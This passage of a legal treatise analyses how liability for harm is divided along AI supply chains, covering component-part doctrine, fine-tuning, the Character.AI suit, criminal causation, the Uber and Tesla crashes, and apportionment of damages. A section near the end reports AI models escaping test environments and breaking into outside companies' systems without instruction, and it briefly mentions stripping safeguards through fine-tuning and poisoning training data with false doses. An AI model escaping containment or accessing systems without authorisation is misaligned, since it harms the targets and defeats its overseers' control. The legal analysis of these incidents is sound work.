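Raw materials count as components under section 5. Fischer (2002) notes that courts seldom hold their suppliers liable, but cites an example from the Restatement (Second) in which a supplier would be liable for coffee beans contaminated with arsenic. A supplier is not responsible for what a manufacturer does with ordinary beans, but these beans were already defective when the manufacturer received them.

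Under the sophisticated-purchaser doctrine, a supplier that sells to an expert buyer can generally leave it to the buyer to warn the public. In *Shell Oil v. Harrison* (Florida, 1982), Shell sold a toxic chemical in bulk, with warnings, to a company that reformulated it and packaged it in one-gallon jugs. After a jug broke in a family's garage, the court held that Shell had no duty to warn the people who bought the jugs. A federal court in Alabama reasoned similarly in 1997 about a supplier of silicone for breast implants, because the implant makers were far better placed to judge the risks.

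A supplier can lose this protection if it knows much more about a danger than the buyer does. This exception could be very important for AI. For example, a developer may know from its own tests that its base model sometimes invents drug doses, while the small company that adapts the model has never tested for this error.

The table applies section 5 to four kinds of AI supplier.

| Supplier | Component defective in itself | Substantial participation |
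|---|---|---|
| Seller of labelled data | The labels are wrong | Designing the labels for the buyer's product |
| Scraper of public data | The data is not what the scraper said it was | Selecting pages for the buyer's product |
| Base-model developer | The model already had the fault before fine-tuning | Helping the customer fine-tune it |
| Open-weight developer | The published model had the fault | Rare, as the developer may not know who uses the model |

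### Sellers and scrapers of data

In case 1 of the dosing error, the dataset builder's wrong labels resemble the arsenic. If section 5 applies, the patient does not have to prove that the builder was careless. The developer's expertise would be a weak defence for the builder, because a warning that some labels may be wrong does not correct them.

The builder's better argument is that a dataset is information, which courts generally do not treat as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's contents. But the court said aeronautical charts were different, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A table of doses that only a training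 program will read seems closer to the chart than to the book. If a court treated the table as information instead, the patient could still sue the builder for negligence.

Defective data is also harder to define than defective coffee beans, because almost every large dataset contains mistakes. Suppose the contract allows errors in 1% of the labels and the builder delivers a dataset with errors in 0.5%. The developer got what it ordered, but one of those errors could still lead to an overdose. A developer that accepts some errors knows it has to test for them, so a court could reasonably treat the agreed rate as the standard between the two companies, though the patient never agreed to any error rate.

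Accurate data can cause harm too. If the builder supplied correct adult doses and the developer sold the system to a children's hospital, the data would not be defective. The builder would be liable under section 5 only if it had helped design a system for children.

Some suppliers may fall outside the section. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a healthcare app company that fine-tunes another organisation's language model on datasets from two unrelated hospitals. Hospitals are in the business of treating patients, so a hospital that shared its records once might not be "engaged in the business" of distributing components.

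A company that scrapes public web pages and sells the text is the closest thing in AI to a supplier of raw materials. The text has many uses, and any developer that buys it knows the web is full of mistakes. The scraper would be more exposed to liability if it claimed that doctors had checked the medical pages, or if it knew that somebody had planted false drug doses and did not tell the buyer.

### Base models that others fine-tune

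A base model is more like an engine. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, the trial judge held that Fuji, which had made only the engine in another company's generator, had no duty to warn the people who died. The comparison is imperfect because a generator maker usually leaves the engine as it is, while a company that fine-tunes a model changes its weights.

Under a New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, a substantial change protects a component's supplier only if the change was a cause of the harm. If a model already recommended ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a company then fine-tuned it to give shorter answers, the base developer would still be liable.

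Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest keeping a copy of the base model and testing it alongside the fine-tuned version. If the base model does not misbehave under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customer's changes. If the base model recommends a tenfold dose in 10 of 1,000 runs and the fine-tuned version does so in 60, the excess-share calculation attributes 50 of the 60 errors, or 83%, to fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably caused any given error.

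The test works less well when the fault comes from a combination of sources. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, lists "bias compounding" among the risks of fine-tuning. A slight bias in the base model and another in the new data might together produce an error that neither would produce alone. The base model would then pass its test but still be a but-for cause of the error. The test also offers no useful comparison if the base model cannot do the customer's task before fine-tuning.

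Lawmakers have tried to settle this by defining a substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg discuss a threshold from the European Union's AI Office, under which a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its fine-tuning used at least a third as much computation as the original training. They consider this threshold insufficient by itself, because someone can disable a model's safeguards with very little computation. They would also count any change that significantly increases the model's risks. They think a company that becomes a provider this way should also count as a manufacturer under EU product liability law, though it would be liable only for the part of the product its changes affected.

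The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Congress has not passed, defines "substantial modification" differently. A change qualifies only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it and it alters the system's purpose, use or design. The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change.

The two approaches can conflict. Suppose a company builds the dosing system using a fine-tuning service sold by the base model's developer. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the company could well become a manufacturer. Under the Senate bill, the developer could not use the exemption because it authorised the change, although the patient would still have to prove that the base model was defective when it was supplied. An advantage of the bill's approach is that developers cannot profit from selling modifications and then deny responsibility for them.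 But it could be hard on a developer that anticipated a modification and had no practical way to make it safe.

Other proposals base liability on control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would make whoever controls a layer of the system liable when that layer fails, and would not let a company shift responsibility by recording a customer as the system's owner. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a developer's liability should fall if a customer removes the safeguards from a model it accesses through an API. That seems right if the developer could not have noticed, but less so if the developer's own monitoring showed what the customer was doing.

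### Google's role in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida considered whether Google could be liable as the maker of part of a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the judge decided only whether they would make the defendants liable if proved.

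According to the complaint, the founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They began working on their start-up while still at Google and left in November 2021. Google later supplied the start-up with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google agreed to license the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

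Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app, alleging that it had contributed intellectual property and AI technology and that the start-up's founders had built the app's underlying model at Google. The judge held that these allegations were sufficient, but that it would not be enough if the start-up had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

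The judge also found that Google could have substantially participated in the integration, partly because the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. This part of the reasoning is less convincing, because a cloud provider may be a but-for cause of every product that runs on its computers without helping to design any of them. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker, and the court did not consider that substantial participation.

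Google also faced a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA. The judge contrasted Google's tailored services with those in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where terrorists had used a platform open to everyone. On this theory, a supplier could be liable for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product even if its own component was sound.

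Section 5 can apply only if the finished app is a product. The judge treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from design choices, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas its characters expressed. A similar distinction could help a claimant who sues over how a developer trained a model rather than over a particular sentence the model produced.

Google disagreed with the ruling and told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app or any component part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Neither side had to prove its account, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement included the founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. According to Fortune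 (2026), the companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights might cite the judge's remark about public technology and argue that, because anyone can use the model, it has not supplied a component to anybody in particular. But publishing a model differs from publishing an idea. The judge compared Google's public technology to the label of a brand-name drug, which a generic manufacturer had copied. A company that downloads an open-weight model does more than imitate it, because the company's product runs the developer's own weights.

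Section 5 also covers those who distribute components without selling them, so a free download could qualify if a business released it. It is less clear whether a model given away as a file is a product, and Ramakrishnan includes open-source release among the limits on the scope of product liability. Even if the section applies, the developer has usually taken no part in designing the customer's product, so the claimant would need to show that the model was defective when the developer published it, for instance because its safeguards were too easy to remove. Otherwise the claimant would have to rely on negligence.

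### Five factors for dividing the chain

In a 2025 article in the Journal of Tort Law, Beatriz Botero Arcila, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, uses the law on components to suggest when each company in an AI value chain should be liable. The proposed factors are the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which precautions would be most efficient, the context in which the system operates, whether suppliers should foresee specific uses and risks, and how much each company contributed to the harm through its participation.

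In the dosing case, suppose a pharmacist would charge $100,000 to check every label, while the developer could compare the model's doses with a reference table for $500. Between these two precautions, the cheapest-precaution factor seems to favor holding the developer liable. The hospital could have left its alert on at no cost, which favors holding the hospital liable instead. However, the developer's test would have protected patients at every hospital, not just this one.

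Cost alone therefore does not identify one responsible company, and it should not excuse a builder that sold obviously wrong labels just because somebody else could have caught them cheaply. Foreseeability also counts against this builder, because it knew it was labelling drug doses, but would count in favour of a scraper of general text. These factors are more useful for deciding how much care to expect from each supplier than for choosing a single defendant. The author's report for Mozilla (2025) similarly proposes that companies along the chain share liability where a claimant can show fault, with stricter rules in some cases.

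### Thousands of people with a few bad records each

A dataset can also come from a crowd. Suppose 5,000 people on a labelling site each label 20 doses and carelessly get three wrong. Of the 100,000 labels, 15,000 are then wrong, and the model starts recommending tenfold doses once 12,000 are wrong. Each worker is a cause of the overdose under the NESS test, though not under the but-for test.

Ordinary workers should not be liable for this. An equal share of the patient's $1,000,000 loss would be $200, which is probably less than the cost of suing one worker and far more than the worker earned from the task. The Restatement's exemption for trivial contributions would protect them only if there were more wrong labels than were needed to cause the harm, so their liability would depend on the mistakes of thousands of strangers. Training-data attribution would not reliably identify the three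 labels that mattered, either.

The dataset case differs from *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which the court held all 26 mill owners liable. Nobody had selected the sewage, and the landowner would have had no one to sue if the mill owners had escaped liability. In the dataset case, somebody recruited the workers, combined their labels and sold or used the result, so an injured person would have someone other than the workers to sue.

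That party could also have found the problem easily. With 15% of the labels wrong, a random check of 30 labels has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. A worker who sees only 20 labels can't know what the rest of the dataset looks like. The *AI LEAD Act* similarly treats "the selection of any data used for training" as part of a system's design, for which the developer is responsible.

Suing the company that assembled the data is also practical. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the data-labelling industry as relatively concentrated and warn that a broad definition of a data supplier could burden individual bloggers and nonprofits such as Wikipedia. A blogger whose posts end up in a training set did not offer them for that purpose. American rules on supplying information can also raise free-speech problems, since the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and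 disseminating information is speech.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes borrowing from the American rules on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This might work for a few companies with records and lawyers, but it would be unfair to a worker who spent ten minutes on a labelling site and cannot prove anything about the model.

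A contributor who deliberately plants false doses in training data to hurt patients has a weak claim to protection from liability, even if only a few records are involved. If hundreds of people do this under a common plan, American tort law can hold each of them responsible for the whole result. The company that selected the data may also be liable if a careful check would have exposed the false doses before training.

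## Causation in criminal law

Someone who plants false doses in training data to hurt patients could go to prison as well as pay damages. Criminal causation tests resemble those in tort, but the prosecutor has to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. In the randomness example, an excess share of 67% was enough for a civil claim, but it would leave an obvious doubt in a criminal trial because one error in three might have happened anyway. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but if a jury wanted 95%, the bad labels would have to raise the error rate 20-fold, for example from 3 wrong doses in 1,000 runs to 60.

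The prosecutor must also prove the state of mind that the offence requires. Many American states base their criminal codes on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and criminally negligent if they fail to notice such a risk and that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness, which is enough for a civil negligence claim, is usually not a crime.

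A criminal court finds each defendant guilty or not guilty. It can't find a developer 30% guilty, and convicting the doctor does not reduce the developer's guilt. If the patient in case 1 of the dosing error had died and all four parties had been grossly negligent, a court could in principle convict all four for the same death.

### But-for causation in *Burrage*

The leading American case on factual causation in criminal law is *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs. Federal law imposes a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. The two medical experts agreed that heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it.

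The Supreme Court held that "results from" requires but-for causation, at least when the drug was not enough to kill the victim by itself. The government had argued that a contributing cause should be enough. Justice Scalia replied that nobody could say how large a contribution would count, and that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A small contribution can still be a but-for cause. For example, if a man weakened by several diseases is poisoned and dies, the poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have survived without it.

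*Burrage* interprets a single statute, but its reasoning would protect many contributors to an AI harm. Each of the 20 contractors who supplied 1,000 wrong labels passes the NESS test, but none is a but-for cause and none supplied enough to cause the harm alone. Under *Burrage*, a jury would have to acquit them all of causing the death, unless they had planned it together. The outcome is less certain for the builders in case 3, because each supplied enough wrong labels to cause the harm alone, and the Court left open whether an independently sufficient cause can count.

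Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code also starts with the but-for test. When a victim receives two fatal wounds simultaneously, its official commentary describes the result as "death from two mortal blows", which makes each blow necessary for that result. Fumerton and Kress criticised this approach in tort, and it has the same weakness in criminal law.

The section then requires courts to compare the harm with the defendant's state of mind. For a crime of recklessness, the harm must fall within the risk the defendant knew about, or else be of the same kind and not "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on liability. For criminal negligence, the relevant risk is the one the defendant should have known about. This is close to the scope-of-risk rule in tort, except that for recklessness the limit depends on what the defendant actually knew. A developer that knew its model sometimes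 made up drug doses could be reckless about an overdose, but not about a data leak it had never considered.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

English criminal law has a firmer rule about later human decisions. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. Supplying the syringe was a but-for cause of the death, but the law treats informed adults of sound mind as responsible for their own choices, so Bosque's free, deliberate and informed act broke the chain of causation. Foreseeability made no difference, even though Kennedy knew that Bosque was going to inject himself.

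Tort courts ask whether a later act was part of the risk that made the earlier conduct careless, so a defendant who would be liable in tort can escape criminal liability under *Kennedy*. If an adult uses a poorly safeguarded model to plan a killing, the developer has not caused the death in English criminal law, even if it expected someone to try. A prosecutor would need to charge a different offence, such as assisting a crime, and prove the state of mind it requires.

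The rule gives little help to the earlier parties in case 1. The doctor who approved the tenfold dose did not know it was tenfold, so the approval was not informed. The rule also does not apply to the acts of children, people who lack capacity, or people acting under deception or duress, so a chatbot company could not rely on it if the user who came to harm was a confused 13-year-old.

State of mind is the more serious obstacle to a prosecution in case 1. In England, manslaughter by gross negligence requires a serious and obvious risk of death. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine images that would have revealed a child's fatal condition. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown. A doctor who never read the dose could argue the same. The prosecutor would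 reply that any doctor knows an unchecked dose of a dangerous drug can kill.

Parliament can also create offences to which the rule in *Kennedy* does not apply. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co* (1998), somebody, probably a vandal, opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords still upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution. In *Kennedy*, the judges confined that decision to offences of this type, which require no guilty state of mind.

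### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had developed the driving software and installed it in the car, a Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber test driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes to prevent others, reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph. A car braking hard from that speed stops in roughly three seconds. But the software could not classify someone outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian, and its label for her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her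 movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then it waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did.

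Vasquez was not watching the road until about a second before the crash. A television programme was streaming on a phone, and the defence later said that Vasquez had been listening to it while reading work messages on another device.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

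| Party | Failure | Probable result if corrected | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Not watching the road | Crash avoided or less severe, according to the NTSB | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Uber | Software that did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian | Time to stop | No charge |
| Uber | Volvo's emergency braking turned off | No crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | No charge |
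| Uber | One person in the car, seldom monitored | Unclear | No charge |
| Arizona | Little oversight of testing | Unclear | No charge |

An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, but so would better software or Volvo's brakes. As in case 1, there were several but-for causes, so the but-for test does not single out the driver. The simulations are unusually good evidence against Uber, since even the three remaining collisions would probably have been survivable. A prosecutor would still need to show that a careful company would have left Volvo's system on. Uber said that Volvo's radar and its own could interfere with each other.

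Vasquez's inattention did not break the chain of causation between Uber's conduct and the crash, because she did not make a deliberate, informed choice to hit anyone, and the risk that a bored driver will stop watching is the main reason to supervise test drivers. Under Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, which Arizona's causation statute closely follows, the crash would fall within the risk created by both Uber and Vasquez.

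### Why only the driver was convicted

In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk was handling the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest. In the letter announcing her decision, she did not analyze causation or anyone's state of mind, but she recommended further investigation of what the driver could have seen. A grand jury in Maricopa County indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

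Proof of fault probably explains the difference. The evidence against Vasquez was a video of one person neglecting a simple task, while the evidence against Uber concerned many decisions by many employees. In Arizona, a company generally commits a serious offence only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A prosecutor would therefore have needed to find one of those people and prove what that person knew.

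That might have been possible. The news site The Information reported in December 2018 that an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed Uber executives days before the crash to warn that the test cars were routinely in accidents. The email suggests that some senior people knew of a general danger, but it doesn't prove that they consciously disregarded the risk of a death like this one. The UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 would have set an easier standard, requiring that the way senior managers organised the testing was a substantial element in a gross breach of duty that caused the death. The Act doesn't require any one manager to be guilty.

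Vasquez's conviction is not a legal finding that the human, rather than the software, killed Herzberg, because endangerment requires no proof of causation. In Arizona it means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so Vasquez would have been just as guilty if Herzberg had jumped out of the way. The case still shows how blame can fall on the nearest human when other people contributed at least as much.

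### Autopilot in Gardena

A second prosecution followed a similar course. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The car left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. They did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents, and nobody charged Tesla. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had registered a hand on the wheel but that the driver had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years of probation in 2023.

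Riad's failure to brake was a but-for cause. Tesla's design may have been one too, if a careful manufacturer would have restricted Autopilot to freeways or monitored drivers more closely. But the plea ended the case before any court considered that question, and Tesla's possible fault would not have been a defence. It could have reduced the driver's share of the damages in a civil trial, and in a criminal trial it could have affected the sentence or helped to show that the driver's reliance on the system was not grossly negligent.

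### When nobody told the agent to break in

Prosecutors in Tempe and Gardena could charge the person behind the wheel, but some AI agents act without anyone in a comparable role. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether such incidents could expose a company to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

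The obstacle is again the defendant's state of mind. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the current statute, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

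Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if the reports on the incident said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment with a confession. But the difference between an agent and an employee would make a prosecution difficult. American federal law attributes an employee's crime to the company if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company, but an AI agent cannot commit a crime, so there is no crime by the agent to attribute to the company.

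Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by CyberScoop, argues that only the first company could plead ignorance, since after several break-ins everyone knows what agents can do. This is a good argument for recklessness but a weaker one for knowledge, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that its own agent is about to. Recklessness alone is not enough under the present statute, since even the offence of recklessly damaging a computer requires intentional access without authorisation.

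### The Senate proposals of autumn 2026

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties at the hearing called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. On 1 October, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill aims to ensure that "AI agent operators and developers are held liable for hacking incidents". *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports only plans to introduce it.

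The bill would amend the hacking statute. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

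The fault standard for developers matters most. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design", which would normally require awareness of the risk. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. A recklessness standard would cover a developer that ignored its own test results, while a negligence standard could also cover one that never ran the tests.

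Federal law occasionally punishes ordinary negligence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (Ninth Circuit, 1999), a railway supervisor in Alaska was off duty when a contractor's digger struck an oil pipeline. The court upheld the supervisor's conviction for negligently polluting a river, because he had failed to have the pipeline protected. A developer that left out a network restriction would be in a comparable position. But a prosecutor might still have to prove that the restriction would have stopped the agent, and a capable agent may find another way out.

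Criminal liability could also discourage disclosure, and much of what the public knows about the break-ins came from the companies. 葉 notes that Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of mandatory reporting of rogue AI models at the hearing. The threat of prosecution would be safer if combined with a duty to report. Ohm favours strict civil liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks, which would avoid the question of intent.

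Other proposals go beyond hacking. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to facilitate crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). Users will usually commit these crimes deliberately, so such a law works best if it punishes the company for its own conduct rather than as the cause of the user's crime.

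The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), known as the GUARD Act, takes that approach. A committee sent it to the full Senate in May 2026. The text on Bill Sponsor would make it unlawful to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding the fact that it risks soliciting minors for sexually explicit conduct. As with endangerment in Arizona, the prosecutor would not have to show that the conduct injured anyone. That removes the problem of causation, but it makes the definition of an unacceptable risk more important, since any chatbot carries some risk.

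### *Paroline* and the loss caused by thousands

A criminal court sometimes has to divide a loss, because it can order a convicted defendant to compensate the victim. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the victim, known as Amy, had been sexually abused as a child, and thousands of people had since viewed images of the abuse. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing child sexual abuse images, two of which showed Amy. Amy sought nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment under a statute requiring offenders to pay the "full amount of the victim's losses".

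Paroline was not a but-for cause of any measurable part of this loss. Amy would have needed the same treatment even if he, one of thousands of possessors, had never seen the images. The trial judge therefore awarded her nothing, but the Fifth Circuit held Paroline liable for the full loss.

The Supreme Court rejected both results by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy accepted that the possessors had together caused the loss, and drew on tort cases in which many small contributions add up to one injury. But he considered it too severe to make one possessor pay for the acts of thousands of strangers. The Court told judges to set an amount that reflects the defendant's "relative role in the causal process" and is neither severe nor token.

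A judge starts with the victim's total losses from the continuing trade in the images, then considers how many people courts have already convicted of contributing to those losses, how many more are likely to be caught, and how many offenders there are altogether. The judge also considers whether the defendant distributed the images or had any part in making them, and how many images of the victim the defendant possessed. Kennedy called these factors rough guideposts, not a formula.

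Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, thought that Amy should receive nothing under the statute as written, because it covered only losses caused by Paroline's own offence and nobody could calculate those. He thought the majority's factors were a guide to relative blame and would produce arbitrary figures. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting alone, would have ordered Paroline to pay the full amount, in instalments if necessary, because Congress had said "full" and Amy should not have to collect small sums from offenders for decades.

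Both dissents identify weaknesses. If $3.4 million were divided equally among 10,000 offenders, each would owe $340, but the judge does not know whether there are 10,000 or 100,000, and most will never appear in court. Congress responded in 2018 by requiring each offender in cases like Paroline's to pay at least $3,000. It kept the relative-role standard and let victims choose a single $35,000 payment from a public fund.

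The factors may work better for a dataset, because a developer can keep a record of every contributor. Splitting the patient's $1,000,000 loss equally among the 20 contractors gives $50,000 each. A judge could raise the share of a contractor that knew its labels were wrong, or of the company that assembled the labels, as *Paroline* does for people who distribute or produce images. But *Paroline* concerned people already convicted of a deliberate crime, so it is weak authority for making careless labellers pay.

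*Paroline* applies more directly to AI-generated images. Federal law on child sexual abuse material covers images altered to show an identifiable child. If someone makes such an image with an AI tool and thousands of people download it, a judge could use the *Paroline* factors to order the maker to pay more than each person who kept a copy. The tool's developer would owe nothing under this statute unless it was also convicted. Judges would set the payments in separate cases, so the payments might not add up to the child's loss.

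## How damages are divided among those at fault

A civil court, unlike the judges in cases like *Paroline*, can often consider everyone who contributed to an injury together and make their shares add up to 100%. It first separates any part of the harm that only some of the parties caused. It then assigns each party a percentage of responsibility for the rest and applies a rule about how much the victim can collect from each. That rule can matter more than the percentages. In case 1 of the dosing error, if the hospital cannot pay, the patient can end up with $600,000 or $1,000,000 under the same percentages, depending on the rule.

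### Separating harm by cause

If two faulty AI agents each delete a different half of a company's records, the court can make each developer pay for the half its agent deleted, without comparing how careless the developers were.

Most injuries cannot be divided that neatly, but some can be divided in part. Suppose a nurse was slow to notice the patient's symptoms after the overdose, and the delay accounts for $200,000 of the $1,000,000 loss. The nurse did not cause the other $800,000 and so cannot owe any of it. The four earlier parties are still causes of the whole loss, because without the overdose there would have been no symptoms to miss.

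Courts disagree about how much proof a division requires. According to Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities*, American claimants originally had to prove each defendant's share of the harm, but courts moved the burden to defendants who wanted to pay only their own share. This seems a sensible rule for AI, since the developer and the deployer usually hold the logs that would show which system did what. English courts accept rough estimates. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a man who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers developed asbestosis, which gets worse with each exposure. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that one employer should pay 75% of his damages.

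### Assigning percentages

Without the nurse, the loss in case 1 is indivisible. Each of the four breaches was a but-for cause of the whole loss, so the court needs a basis other than but-for causation for dividing responsibility.

The main American guide to dividing damages is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*. Its reporters, Powers and Green (2000), wrote it after nearly every state had adopted some form of comparative fault, which divides a loss by percentages of fault. Section 8 lists two kinds of factor for assigning those percentages. The first is the nature of each person's conduct, including whether they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the "strength of the causal connection" between the conduct and the harm.

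Suppose a jury in case 1 finds the dataset builder 10% responsible, the developer 30%, the hospital 40% and the doctor 20%. It might reason that the hospital knew what the alert was for and switched it off anyway, while the developer skipped a cheap test that would have protected every patient. The doctor's lapse was serious but concerned one prescription. The dataset builder was also careless, but was far from the patient and could expect somebody to test the model.

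Most of that reasoning is about blame, because the but-for test cannot rank the four breaches. Goudkamp and Klar go further in *Apportionment of Damages for Contributory Negligence* and treat "causal potency", the British term for the strength of a causal connection, as an empty concept.

 

The idea goes back to *Davies v Swan Motor* (1949), in which a man riding on the steps of a dustcart died when a bus hit it. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages by 20% for the man's own carelessness. Lord Justice Denning wrote that the reduction should reflect both causal potency and blame, but did not explain how to measure causal potency. His example suggests that blame affects the reduction more. Standing on the steps contributes just as much to the accident whether the person is a careless employee or a boy at play, he wrote, but the blame may be very different. Similarly, a technician who disabled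 the hospital's alert to save time deserves more blame than one who disabled it by misreading a settings menu, although the patient gets the same overdose.

The Restatement's commentary gives more guidance on judging the strength of a causal connection. Jurors are to consider how attenuated the connection is, when each person acted, and how the risks they created compare with the actual harm. Goudkamp and Klar object that this comes close to saying the strength of the connection depends on its strength. They point out that Canadian courts divide damages without considering causal strength and compare only how far each party fell below the standard of care.

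Their criticism is strongest for cases like the dosing error, where each breach was necessary for the whole loss. Causal contributions are easier to compare when they can be measured in amounts, as with the sewage from the 26 mills. A court also needs a basis other than blame for dividing damages when it holds a developer strictly liable for a defective product, since the developer may not have been careless. American courts often compare causal contributions in such cases, but Goudkamp and Klar find that the courts generally assert a percentage without explaining it.

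The percentages are better understood as judgements of fairness than as measurements. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl had stepped out from behind a school minibus and been hit by a car. The trial judge reduced her damages by 90%, the Scottish appeal court by 70%, and the UK Supreme Court by 50%, with two of its five judges dissenting.

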